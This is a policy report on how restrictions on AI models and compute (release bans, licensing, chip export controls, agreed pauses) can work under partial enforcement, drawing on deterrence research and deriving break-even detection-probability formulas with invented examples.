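# Designing AI model and compute restrictions that work when enforcement is only partial

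## What the restrictions are and why they can be enforced only in part

Restrictions on AI models and computing power are laws, licences, government orders and treaties that limit who may build or release the most capable AI systems and who may buy the hardware they require. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since late 2022. California passed a law in 2025 that places safety duties on the largest developers, and in September 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to temporarily halt advanced AI development. These measures are a small part of AI law. In 2025, US state legislators alone introduced more than 1,200 AI bills, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision-making software, and enacted almost 150, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers.

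No authority can enforce a restriction on AI models or compute against everyone it covers. A rule is partially enforceable when authorities will detect and punish only some violations. Most laws are like this, including speed limits and income tax, and few people conclude that speed limits are pointless. Somebody will always be able to break an AI restriction, so its value depends on how many people do and whether they include those who could cause the most damage.

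### Weights, compute and thresholds

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed, or publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, modify them and run them on their own or rented machines (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Publication is hard to undo, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) reports that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

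Compute means the chips and computing operations used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, each a single multiplication or addition. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25.

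Legislators chose training compute because it tracks ability fairly well. The research group Epoch AI notes that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests. But compute is a proxy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research shows danger beginning at 10^26. Supporters of the first California bill to rely on that number meant it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Over time, a fixed threshold also catches too many models, because more of them cross it as computing gets cheaper. Regulators must then either cope with the large number or keep raising the threshold.

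These are flaws in what the restrictions target, which is a separate problem from partial enforceability. A dangerous model below the threshold breaks no rule, so even complete inspection would not find a violation.

### Four kinds of restriction

A release ban forbids developers from publishing a model's weights, and a hosting ban forbids websites and cloud companies from storing and serving them. MacCarthy thinks banning all open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but he wants to ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. For open weights, such a ban would work through the companies that distribute or run copies, which include Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

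Licensing and audit duties keep an activity legal on the condition that the developer gets permission first or lets an outsider check it. LawAI describes licensing proposals under which cloud providers would refuse to start a training run above a compute threshold until the government had approved it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. SB 53, the narrower law that followed, relies mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

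Controls on chips and training compute act on the inputs to AI. They include export controls, requirements that cloud companies verify who is renting their machines, and requirements that owners of large computing clusters report them. According to LawAI, hardware suits such controls because an authority can count chips and withhold them, and the data centres that hold them in bulk are easy to spot. The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories need. These stages are control points, meaning places in the supply or use of AI where an authority needs to watch only a few parties.

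An agreed pause stops some class of development until a condition holds. A legislature can impose one at home. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a halt to advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and review processes in place. Governments can also agree on a pause by treaty. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they rest largely on control of hardware, so a pause has whatever weaknesses chip controls have. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored ones, and finding the chips that are already outside. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because as dangerous training comes to need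 less compute, the facilities worth finding get smaller and more numerous.

### Who has to obey

The people and companies under these rules fall into three groups of very different size.

| Restriction | A few labs | Thousands of firms | Millions of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release or hosting | Developers that would publish weights | Model hosts, cloud companies, businesses running the model | Anyone with a copy, if the ban covers possession or use |
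| Licensing and audit duties | The main target | Cloud companies, if they must check for a licence | Almost nobody |
| Controls on chips and training compute | As the largest buyers | Chip makers, traders, cloud companies, data-centre owners | Few, since the target is specialised AI chips |
| Agreed pause | The main target | Owners of large chip clusters | Almost nobody, since frontier training costs too much |

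Frontier developers, the companies that train models above the compute threshold set in a law, are few enough for a regulator to know them all by name, because the work is so expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such firms in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a system. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts roughly five to eight companies under SB 53's fuller duties, which apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. The world total is not much larger. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 models from a dozen developers that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. (Brookings is wrong that no existing model reaches California's threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations.)

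The firms in the middle are harder to monitor. They range from giant cloud companies to small chip resellers, and include many businesses that run someone else's model. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining roughly 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Public information was therefore enough to trace more than three-quarters of the world's stock, but knowing who owns a chip is not enough to know what it is computing.

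Individuals are the hobbyists, students and researchers who download open-weight models, along with a small number of people who mean harm. LawAI takes it for granted that agencies cannot monitor all end users. Restrictions on the labs need not touch this group. The blogger danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that halting frontier development does not require a ban on open weights, since developers without enormous compute cannot use today's open models to build much stronger ones. (danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models.)

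Events in June 2026 showed how much these groups differ. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two strongest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, Khawam writes, so it switched the models off for everybody. They stayed off for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Anthropic had complied fully and gone further than the order required, since American customers lost access too. The day after the order, as Lawfare reported, the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. The department had no one it could order to cut off access to the downloaded copies.

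### Why enforcement stays partial

LawAI suggests that policymakers ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter. AI restrictions face problems on all three. Publishing weights is a public act, and a regulator can easily see whether a developer submitted a model for review. It is much harder to see whether a lab's internal safety practice matches its published plan, so enforcement there depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and uncover less. The enforcing agency also needs legal authority, technical staff and money, and without them a duty may go unenforced. Even after an investigator has identified what foreign or anonymous violators did, the agency may be unable to penalize them.

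The easiest actors to watch are large, established companies with reputations to protect, but a rule that binds only them may work against its own aims. LawAI warns that if newcomers can enter the market cheaply, such a rule may just move the activity to less scrupulous providers.

### How a partly enforced rule changes behaviour

A restriction can work by deterrence, which leads an actor to choose not to violate it, or by prevention, which stops an attempted violation. A customs officer who seizes a crate of chips prevents a violation, and the seizure deters another trader who hears about it and turns down the next order. Many measures do some of each, but deterrence and prevention fail differently, because someone who cannot be deterred can sometimes still be stopped.

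The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the research agency of the US Justice Department, treats deterrence as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its negative consequences. Three properties of a sanction affect that choice: certainty (how likely it is), severity (how large it is) and swiftness (how soon it follows the violation). For certainty, this report uses the detection probability, which is the chance that the authorities find a given violation and attribute it to the violator within a stated time. The time limit matters because if a forbidden training run is discovered three years later, the model has already existed for three years.

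Multiplying gives the expected sanction:

expected sanction = detection probability × everything a caught violator loses

The sanction includes lost contracts, lost access to chips and a damaged reputation as well as the fine. A firm with a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million faces an expected sanction of $1 million, and so does a firm with a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million. But criminologists have found that the likelier sanction usually deters more, an idea that goes back to Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century. Deterrence depends on the perceived detection probability, which is the chance of being caught as the would-be violator sees it, so an inspection programme that nobody has heard of may catch people without deterring anyone.

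Income tax is a familiar example of partial enforcement. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*, and processed 271.4 million returns and other forms that year, according to its *SOI Tax Stats*. That is roughly one audit for every 545 filings, though audits usually concern earlier years. Yet the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2021* (2023) estimates that taxpayers paid 84.9 percent of what they owed voluntarily and on time. Of the remaining $688 billion, the IRS expected to collect only $63 billion through enforcement and late payment, leaving more than nine-tenths uncollected.

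Misreporting varies widely around the average. According to IRS figures, people misreport 1 percent of income where employers or others both report the payment and withhold the tax, 6 percent where they only report it, and 55 percent where there is little or no reporting, as with many sole proprietors. Withholding works mostly by prevention, since the government receives the money before the worker can keep it. Reporting works by detection. The IRS already has the employer's figure, so the audit rate badly understates the risk of lying about a salary. Sole proprietors also differ from employees in other ways, and some of their misreporting is honest error, so the gap may not be due entirely to reporting and withholding. Nor can fear of detection easily explain why people correctly report almost half of the income that the IRS can barely see. But it is hard to attribute a gap between 1 and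 55 percent to character. In AI, cloud companies and model hosts could play a role somewhat like the employer's, while a hobbyist with a downloaded model is closer to the sole proprietor.

### The dispute

Opponents of AI restrictions argue that a rule without full enforcement burdens people who obey the law without stopping dangerous actors. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a US ban on open weights "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad download the files anyway. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges governments to drop export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs, and R Street argues that the June order helped Chinese developers. LawAI, which takes no side on particular policies, warns that a measure nobody can meaningfully enforce "may be worse than no intervention at all", because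 it creates an illusion of oversight. Supporters reply that making violations harder and riskier for most actors is enough to matter. MacCarthy argues that someone still has to host or run dangerous models, and that US law can reach the large platforms and server operators. Ordinary companies would avoid a model that had been driven underground, much as they avoid other things sold on the dark web. MacCarthy adds that governments ban guns and copyright infringement without expecting perfect obedience, but concedes that the real gap is offshore, where only international cooperation would help. Khawam takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right control points.

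How much a partly enforced restriction helps depends largely on the kind of harm it is meant to reduce. If harm grows with the number of users, as it does with routine fraud, then turning away nine users in ten removes most of it, and the supporters are right even if the tenth user gets through. If one group with one copy of a model could start a pandemic, the tenth user may account for nearly all of the risk, and stopping the other nine reduces it very little.

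Any particular restriction therefore has to be judged separately for each group of actors. The designer first works out what each group would gain from a violation and lose if the authorities found it, then calculates the detection probability at which violating stops being worthwhile. If the actual probability is lower, the designer tries to raise it separately for each group, since a method that works for eight labs can't track a million downloads. Sanctions come next, because their size and speed can make up for some of the detection that is still missing. The designer then directs the enforcement budget to where it changes behaviour most, and finally tests the whole rule, including the burden it places on people who would have behaved well without it.

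## What research shows about the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

Most of what researchers know about deterrence comes from street crime. In *Deterrence*, a chapter for a report on reforming criminal justice, Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more than the severity of the legal consequences. This finding is narrower than the common saying that certain punishment works better than harsh punishment, because nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of getting caught. After police catch someone, prosecutors still have to bring charges and courts have to convict and sentence, so the chance of punishment is the product of several probabilities. If police catch half of all burglars, prosecutors charge half of those, and courts convict and sentence half of the defendants, one burglar in eight receives a sentence. Nagin finds nothing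 in the evidence to support laws that make prison mandatory after an arrest, even though such laws also make punishment more certain.

Arrest may matter so much because family and employers often react to it without waiting for the sentence, and losing a job can hurt more than a fine. Nagin thinks penalties still matter, since a person has little reason to fear getting caught if nothing unpleasant follows. The effect also isn't the same everywhere. The National Institute of Justice quotes an earlier essay in which Nagin wrote that deterrent effects "range from none to seemingly very large."

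### Evidence from policing

Cities with more crime tend to hire more police, so simply comparing cities can make policing look ineffective. Researchers therefore study cases where policing changed for reasons unrelated to crime. Nagin's starkest example is Denmark in September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested the entire police force. Robbery, which visible policing does much to deter, rose sharply, while fraud was affected less. In Washington, D.C., four terrorism alerts between March 2002 and July 2003 brought extra officers to the area around the National Mall, perhaps 50 percent more by anecdotal accounts, and crime fell. In Cincinnati, officers made fewer arrests for minor offences after a riot in 2001 and a federal investigation, and crime rose.

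In one randomized experiment, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some of the highest-crime locations in Minneapolis and compared them with similar places that got no extra patrols. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin cites a review of nine such evaluations, seven of which found significant reductions, with no sign that much of the crime had moved to nearby areas.

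Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed the economics research, mostly from the previous twenty years, and reached a similar but more cautious view. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of attractive legal work, and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions, but they called the evidence for deterrence as a whole mixed. One difficulty is separating deterrence from the crime that police prevent by locking up people who would have committed more of it.

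Nagin distinguishes between police as "apprehension agents", who catch people after a crime, and as "sentinels", whose presence deters people from committing one. Nagin believes that most of the deterrence comes from the sentinel role. Studies of faster responses to emergency calls found no improvement in catching offenders, perhaps because most people call long after the offender has left, and better investigations probably add little either. The policing studies therefore measure how someone thinking about a robbery responds to seeing more police officers, which is related to, but not the same as, the effect of raising the detection probability from 10 to 20 percent.

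### Evidence from longer sentences

Longer sentences also prevent crime by keeping people in prison, so researchers who want to isolate deterrence look for cases where the threat changes before the prison population does. An eighteenth birthday is a good example, because in most US states it moves a young person from the juvenile courts to the much harsher adult ones. Lee and McCrary tracked arrests in Florida week by week and found no significant drop at 18. Hjalmarsson used a national survey and found that young men's estimate of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. That fits Nagin's narrow version of the principle, because turning 18 changed the chance of jail after an arrest rather than the chance of being arrested.

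Under California's three-strikes law, passed in 1994, someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for a third felony, which at the time could be a minor one. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious felony but convicted of a lesser offense. If the difference between the groups was mostly luck in court, any later difference in arrests should come from the threat of the longer sentence. According to Nagin, those with two strikes had about 20 percent fewer arrests.

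Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, a review for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, obtained the data and found that the groups were less alike than they had seemed. The two-strike group had averaged 7.57 earlier arrests and the comparison group 8.53, so the two-strike group would be expected to have fewer new arrests even without deterrence. The apparent effect was also largely confined to drug crimes, with essentially no effect on the violent and property crimes that make up the national crime rate. It would be odd for the threat of a life sentence to deter drug dealing but not burglary. Roodman also rechecked a study by Abrams of laws that add prison time for using a gun. The estimated effect on gun robberies was no longer statistically significant when he used data that covered more of the country and handled gaps in the data better.

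The strongest evidence that longer sentences deter crime comes from Italy, which released about 22,000 people, 36 percent of its prisoners, in August 2006. Anyone who committed a sufficiently serious new crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore have very different amounts of time left to serve, depending on when they had gone to prison. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each additional month remaining on the old sentence reduced the chance of a return to prison by 0.16 percentage points over seven months. Those with more time remaining had also spent less time in Italy's overcrowded prisons, which might explain some of their better behaviour, but Roodman's best guess is that deterrence was the main cause. The threat was also unusually personal, because each prisoner knew exactly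 how many months were at stake, whereas most people barely notice when a legislature changes a sentencing law.

Economists compare such results with an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1 percent change in another factor. The table shows the effect of a 10 percent change, so it scales down the Minneapolis result, which came from a doubling of patrols.

| Study | What increased | Effect of a 10 percent increase | Main doubt |
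|---|---|---|---|
| Chalfin and McCrary, US cities, 1960–2010 | Police numbers | About 5 percent less crime, weighted by its cost | Includes the effect of locking people up |
| Sherman and Weisburd, Minneapolis | Patrols at the worst locations | About 1 percent fewer crime calls | More patrols may not mean proportionately more arrests |
| *Does Three Strikes Deter?* | Threatened sentence | 1.2 percent fewer arrests | The groups had different arrest records |
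| Abrams, US states | Added sentences for gun crimes | About 1 percent fewer gun robberies | The effect fades with fuller data |
| Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, Italy | Threatened sentence | 7.4 percent fewer convictions | Those facing longer threats had served less time |

The Minneapolis effect is about the same size as the three-strikes effect, and the Italian effect is the largest of all, so these figures do not justify the National Institute of Justice's description of the certainty of being caught as "vastly more powerful" than punishment. The better argument for certainty is that studies repeatedly find effects from policing, while the effects of long sentences tend to shrink when researchers re-examine them. Nagin's earlier review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), found at most a modest effect from lengthening sentences that were already long.

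In a randomized trial of unpaid court fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay, a result they named "the miracle of the cells." Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns. Raising a sentence from twenty years to twenty-five may have almost no effect, even though a few days in jail can deter people much more than no penalty.

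### How people judge the risk

Deterrence depends on what potential offenders believe, and their beliefs can be very inaccurate. In *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties by telephone and compared their impressions of punishment with official statistics. People in counties that punished more generally did not think punishment was more certain, severe or swift.

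According to *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research*, some criminologists see this mismatch as a challenge to deterrence theory itself, while others consider it misleading and uninformative. The second view has some merit. People who would never rob a shop have no reason to know the local arrest rate for robbery, and a telephone survey mostly reaches people like that. It matters more whether people who do consider offending learn from what happens to them.

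Offenders seem to adjust their estimates of the chance of being caught, but slowly. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) used repeated interviews with more than 1,300 young offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia. An arrest raised an offender's estimate by about 6 percent, compared with committing a crime and getting away with it. Experienced offenders changed their estimates less. "Bayesian" means that people combine new evidence with what they already believed, and a simplified example shows why experience matters. Someone who has been arrested once in four offences puts the risk at 25 percent. Another arrest raises that estimate to 40 percent, while another escape lowers it to 20 percent. Someone arrested ten times in forty offences also starts at 25 percent, but one more arrest raises the estimate only to about 27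 percent.

Publicity can also change beliefs about the risk of being caught, at least for a while. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive above a set blood alcohol level, and deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably but soon began to climb back. According to Roodman, the sociologist H. Laurence Ross thought publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being caught, and that they gradually learned it was lower. In 1970 the police were giving one breath test for every two million miles driven.

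### Whether certainty has a threshold

Some researchers have suggested that the chance of being caught deters crime only above a certain level. Tittle and Rowe (1974) compared cities and counties in Florida and found that crime fell as the share of crimes ending in arrest rose, but only once that share reached about 30 percent. Brown (1978) looked for the same pattern in California and found it only in smaller cities.

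The method has a serious flaw because recorded crimes are the numerator of the crime rate and the denominator of the arrest rate. A police force that starts recording more minor crimes will therefore appear to have both more crime and a lower arrest rate, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Nagin adds that arrests per reported crime leave out the crimes people decided against because the risk looked too high.

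In *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory*, Loughran, Pogarsky and colleagues (2012) avoided the arithmetic problem by asking young offenders to estimate the risk of being caught themselves. Perceived risk had little effect on offending until the estimate reached roughly 30 to 40 percent, and the effect grew stronger again above about 80 percent. The agreement with the Florida result may be a coincidence, because the Florida figure is a share of recorded crimes, while this one is a belief held by teenagers with serious criminal records.

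If deterrence generally required at least a 30 percent chance of being caught, policing could do little about theft in much of the United States. Police there often solve under 15 percent of property crimes, compared with 59 percent of homicides, according to the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Chalfin and McCrary found that extra police reduce violent crime more than property crime, which is compatible with a threshold, though other explanations would also fit. An AI regulator that raised a trader's perceived chance of detection from 2 to 10 percent would multiply the expected sanction by five, but if there is a threshold at 30 percent, the trader's behavior might not change. It would be a mistake to write the 30 percent figure into a policy or to assume that every percentage point has the same effect.

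### Quick, mild punishment

Researchers have studied the swiftness of punishment much less. Nagin points out that it is hard to measure and that even the theory is ambiguous. People would rather pay a fine later, but someone facing jail might reasonably want to get it over with.

The best-known test is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, which a Honolulu judge started in 2004. Under ordinary probation, officers often let many violations pass and then asked a court to impose a long prison term. Under HOPE, the judge warned people that every violation would lead to jail, gave them frequent random drug tests, and promptly jailed those who failed, usually for a few days. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) evaluated the programme in a randomized trial of 493 people. Over a year, police arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 percent of the group on ordinary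 probation. The HOPE group failed 13 percent of its drug tests, compared with 46 percent for the other group.

The results were so good that the US Justice Department funded a larger trial, with more than 1,500 people in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) found no overall reduction in arrests, although the four counties had followed the programme fairly closely. Hawaii's ordinary probation may have been unusually lax, which would have made any improvement look large, or the judge who ran HOPE may have been unusually persuasive. A regulator cannot count on quick, mild penalties working everywhere. HOPE also tested people constantly, so the Hawaiian result does not show what effect quick penalties have when most violations go unnoticed.

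### When larger penalties deter more

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which most later economic work builds on, people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the expected sanction, and their attitude to risk determines whether a likelier penalty or a larger one deters them more. A risk-neutral firm would be equally deterred by a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million, since the expected loss is $1 million either way. A risk-averse firm would be deterred more by the 10 percent chance, because losing $10 million is more than five times as bad for it as losing $2 million. Only a risk-seeking firm would be deterred more by the likelier, smaller loss. So if offenders do respond more to certainty than to severity, either they like risk or the model leaves something out.

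*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2009) tested the model on 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, a student could pay a known cost to comply with a rule or could violate it and risk an inspection and a fine. Friesen raised the chance of inspection while lowering the fine, so the expected fine stayed the same. Students were paid real money, but for only one of the rounds. A separate set of lottery choices showed that 83 percent of them were risk-averse.

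In the rounds where complying cost more than the expected fine, larger fines with fewer inspections usually produced more compliance than smaller fines with more inspections. Of ten comparisons, six showed significantly less compliance when inspections became more likely and fines smaller, and two showed no significant change. In Friesen's statistical model, each percentage-point increase in the chance of inspection, offset by a lower fine, reduced the probability of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point. In the rounds where complying cost less than the expected fine, the balance between inspections and fines mostly made no difference. Many partly enforced rules are in the first situation, with an expected fine below the cost of complying.

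Other laboratory results conflict. Friesen describes an experiment by Block and Gerety in which students responded more to the size of the fine and prisoners more to the chance of detection. A measure of attitudes to risk found no difference between the two groups. Nagin and Pogarsky found that the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, even among students. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee, in *Economic Experiments to Compare the Effectiveness of Punishment Severity*, found that harsher punishment did not change the scores people reported for themselves on a five-minute quiz. Laboratory experiments also leave out shame, prison and lost jobs, and participants know the exact odds of being caught, which hardly anybody knows in real life.

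Laboratory experiments leave out some of the losses from being caught, which may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a firm caught breaking a rule pays a $1 million fine and loses $9 million in contracts, and the chance of detection is 10 percent. The expected sanction is $1 million. Doubling the chance of detection adds $1 million, because it also doubles the chance of losing the contracts, while doubling the fine adds only $100,000. A firm can therefore respond more to a higher chance of detection than to a larger fine without being risk-seeking. *The certainty versus the severity of punishment, repeat offenders, and stigmatization* (Mungan, 2017) uses stigma and repeat offending to reconcile the laboratory results with what criminologists believe. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* offers another explanation, in which offenders give less weight to money they would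 receive in the future.

Outside the laboratory, larger fines can reduce violations. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2004), in *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines*, found that drivers in Israel and San Francisco ran far fewer red lights after the fine went up. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights on average, but a higher fine reduced their violations by the same proportion as everyone else's. This makes it harder to argue that harsher penalties fail to deter criminals because criminals are a different kind of person, and the reason may instead lie in the penalty.

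Added years in prison are an odd sort of penalty, because they come last. Suppose that someone cares 20 percent more about this year than about next year, and so on into the future. For that person, adding five years to a five-year sentence makes it only about 40 percent worse, since the new years start after the old ones end. Doubling a fine that is due immediately doubles the loss. The sentences in the American studies were also long to begin with, whereas a traffic fine starts small, so an increase falls on the steep part of Nagin's curve. (Fines do stop working at some point, since nobody can pay more than they have.)

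Deterrence also varies with the type of offence. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009) combined 700 studies and found the most significant deterrent effects for minor crimes, administrative offences and breaches of informal social norms. It also found signs that the choice of research method influenced the results, which is another reason not to rely heavily on any single estimate.

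### What carries over to AI

Unlike a teenager stealing a car in Florida, a frontier developer deciding whether to skip a required safety test has lawyers, accountants and time to think. Friesen argues that students are a reasonable stand-in for people who make decisions about regulation, because many of them become managers. In a study of actual companies, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2023) found that certainty and severity each affected water pollution from US chemical plants when both were high. For AI labs, the expected sanction (the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty) is therefore a better place to start than the principle that certainty deters more than severity. The chance of detection deserves extra weight if most of the loss would come from the reactions of customers, investors or chip suppliers, and the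 size of the penalty deserves extra weight if the sanction could threaten the company's survival.

The principle probably fits small chip traders and individual users somewhat better, but they still differ from burglars. A reseller is also in business to make money, and the Israeli drivers show that ordinary people respond to fines. A larger problem is that individuals may not know the risk. If residents of large counties cannot tell whether their own courts are strict, a student downloading a model is unlikely to know how often anyone enforces a rule about downloads.

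Nagin's distinction between sentinels and investigators also applies roughly to AI. A cloud company that checks a customer before a large training run begins is somewhat like a sentinel, such as an officer on a street corner, because the customer can still turn back. An agency that reconstructs the run from records a year later is more like a detective. The policing evidence mostly favors sentinels. This is an argument by analogy, and companies may well fear investigators more than robbers do, but it is a reason not to spend the whole enforcement budget on investigations after the fact.

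New AI rules have almost no enforcement history, so people have little experience judging the risk. They are like the offender with four offences rather than forty in the simplified learning example, and the first few cases could change their beliefs a lot. A quick, well-publicized case might make the rule look stronger than it is. One obvious violation that goes unpunished would make it look weaker than it is, and with only five to ten American frontier developers, all of them would hear about it. The British drink-driving law suggests that an announcement can produce some compliance at first, but that the effect wears off unless real enforcement follows.

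This research applies least well to AI when violations are rare. A trader who makes 20 illegal shipments, each with an independent 5 percent chance of detection, has a 64 percent chance of being caught at least once. A developer that conducts one secret training run at the same odds has only a 5 percent chance of being caught, and has no earlier attempt to learn from. Minneapolis was better off with 6 to 13 percent fewer calls about crime, but a similar reduction in the chance of a single catastrophic violation would leave most of the danger in place.

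Researchers can test whether a higher fine reduces red-light running because drivers run thousands of red lights. No one could study forbidden training runs this way. If one happens once in ten years, a decade without one is weak evidence that the rule works, so a regulator has to rely more on calculation.

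## How to calculate the detection probability a restriction needs

The calculation begins with a single actor's choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 essay on the economics of crime, weighs an offence against whatever else the offender could do with the same time and resources. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, reduce the choice to three values. In their version, an actor violates a rule if

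(1 − p) × value of an unpunished violation + p × value of a punished violation > value of complying

where p is the chance of punishment. They compare the decision to buying a lottery ticket. The break-even detection probability, written p*, is the value of p that makes the two sides equal. The simplest case assumes that authorities punish every violator they detect, and that the actor cares only about the average result in money.

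### Two formulas

Let g be the violator's gain compared with complying. If a lab skips a required test and releases its model four months early, g is four months of sales plus sales to any customers the lab would otherwise have lost to a competitor, not the model's whole revenue.

Suppose the violator keeps the gain whatever happens, and loses an amount S if the authorities find the violation. On average the violation is worth g − pS, which is zero when

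p* = g / S

Now suppose the authorities also take the gain away and charge a fine F. The violator ends up with g if nobody finds out and pays F if somebody does, so the violation is worth (1 − p)g − pF, which is zero when

p* = g / (g + F)

The second formula is the first with the forfeited gain counted as part of the loss. If a violator keeps a gain larger than S, p* is above 100 percent and even perfect inspection will not deter the violation. With forfeiture, any fine brings p* below 100 percent, although a small fine leaves it close to 100.

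Legislators usually know roughly how often inspectors find violations. To find how large the sanction has to be, they can solve the same formulas for S or F.

| Chance of detection | Loss needed if the violator keeps the gain | Fine needed on top of forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times the gain | Equal to the gain |
| 25 percent | 4 times | 3 times |
| 10 percent | 10 times | 9 times |
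| 1 percent | 100 times | 99 times |

Forfeiture therefore adds a lot of deterrence when detection is likely and almost none when it is rare. Friehe (2011), in *A Note on the Deterrence Effects of the Forfeiture of Illegal Gains*, shows that forfeiture can even increase crime if offenders can spend money on avoiding detection, presumably because an offender with more to lose has more reason to hide, and hiding lowers p.

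These formulas give the sanction that stops a violation. Many economists would instead set the fine so that the average penalty equals the harm. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect it 25 percent of the time, the fine would be $4,000, the harm divided by the chance of detection. Someone who gains $1,500 from the act would still go ahead and pay $1,000 on average, and these economists would not object, because the gain is larger than the harm. A ban on dangerous models, however, is meant to stop violations. Becker shows that the two approaches agree if every violation does more harm than the violator gains and enforcement costs nothing, because the best policy is then a punishment large enough to end all violations.

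### Three examples with invented figures

A lab expects to gain $500 million by releasing a model before the regulator has approved it. The law imposes a fine of $5 million for each day the model stays on sale, and the lab expects 120 days of fines if it is caught, or $600 million. If the lab would keep the gain even when caught, the break-even detection probability, p*, is 500/600, or 83 percent. If the regulator can also take the gain, p* is 500/1,100, or 45 percent.

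The first of those results is fragile. If the early release were worth $700 million instead of $500 million, even certain detection would not deter a lab that kept its gain. Delay also weakens deterrence. If the lab pays the $600 million three years later, and values money 10 percent less for each year it has to wait, the fine is equivalent to $437 million today, which is less than the $500 million gain. Daily fines add another problem when most of the gain comes in the first few weeks, as it might for a lab trying to beat a competitor to market. Such a lab could withdraw the model after 60 days, pay $300 million and still profit.

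Losses other than fines can matter more than any of this. If the lab would also lose $1.4 billion in contracts, p* falls from 83 to 25 percent without any change in the law. A regulator who counts only the fine may therefore overestimate how much detection the rule needs, but will underestimate it if they expect customers to leave and they don't.

A chip trader can make $5 million on an illegal shipment. If the authorities find it, the trader loses $10 million of goods and pays a $20 million fine. The break-even detection probability is 5/(5 + 30), or 14 percent. This is much lower than the lab's because the trader would lose six times the possible profit.

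Suppose a million hobbyists each get $50 a year of enjoyment from running a forbidden model, and the authorities catch 1,000 of them each year. The chance of detection is 0.1 percent, so the fine would have to be $50,000 to offset the enjoyment. With a $500 fine, the authorities would have to catch 100,000 people a year.

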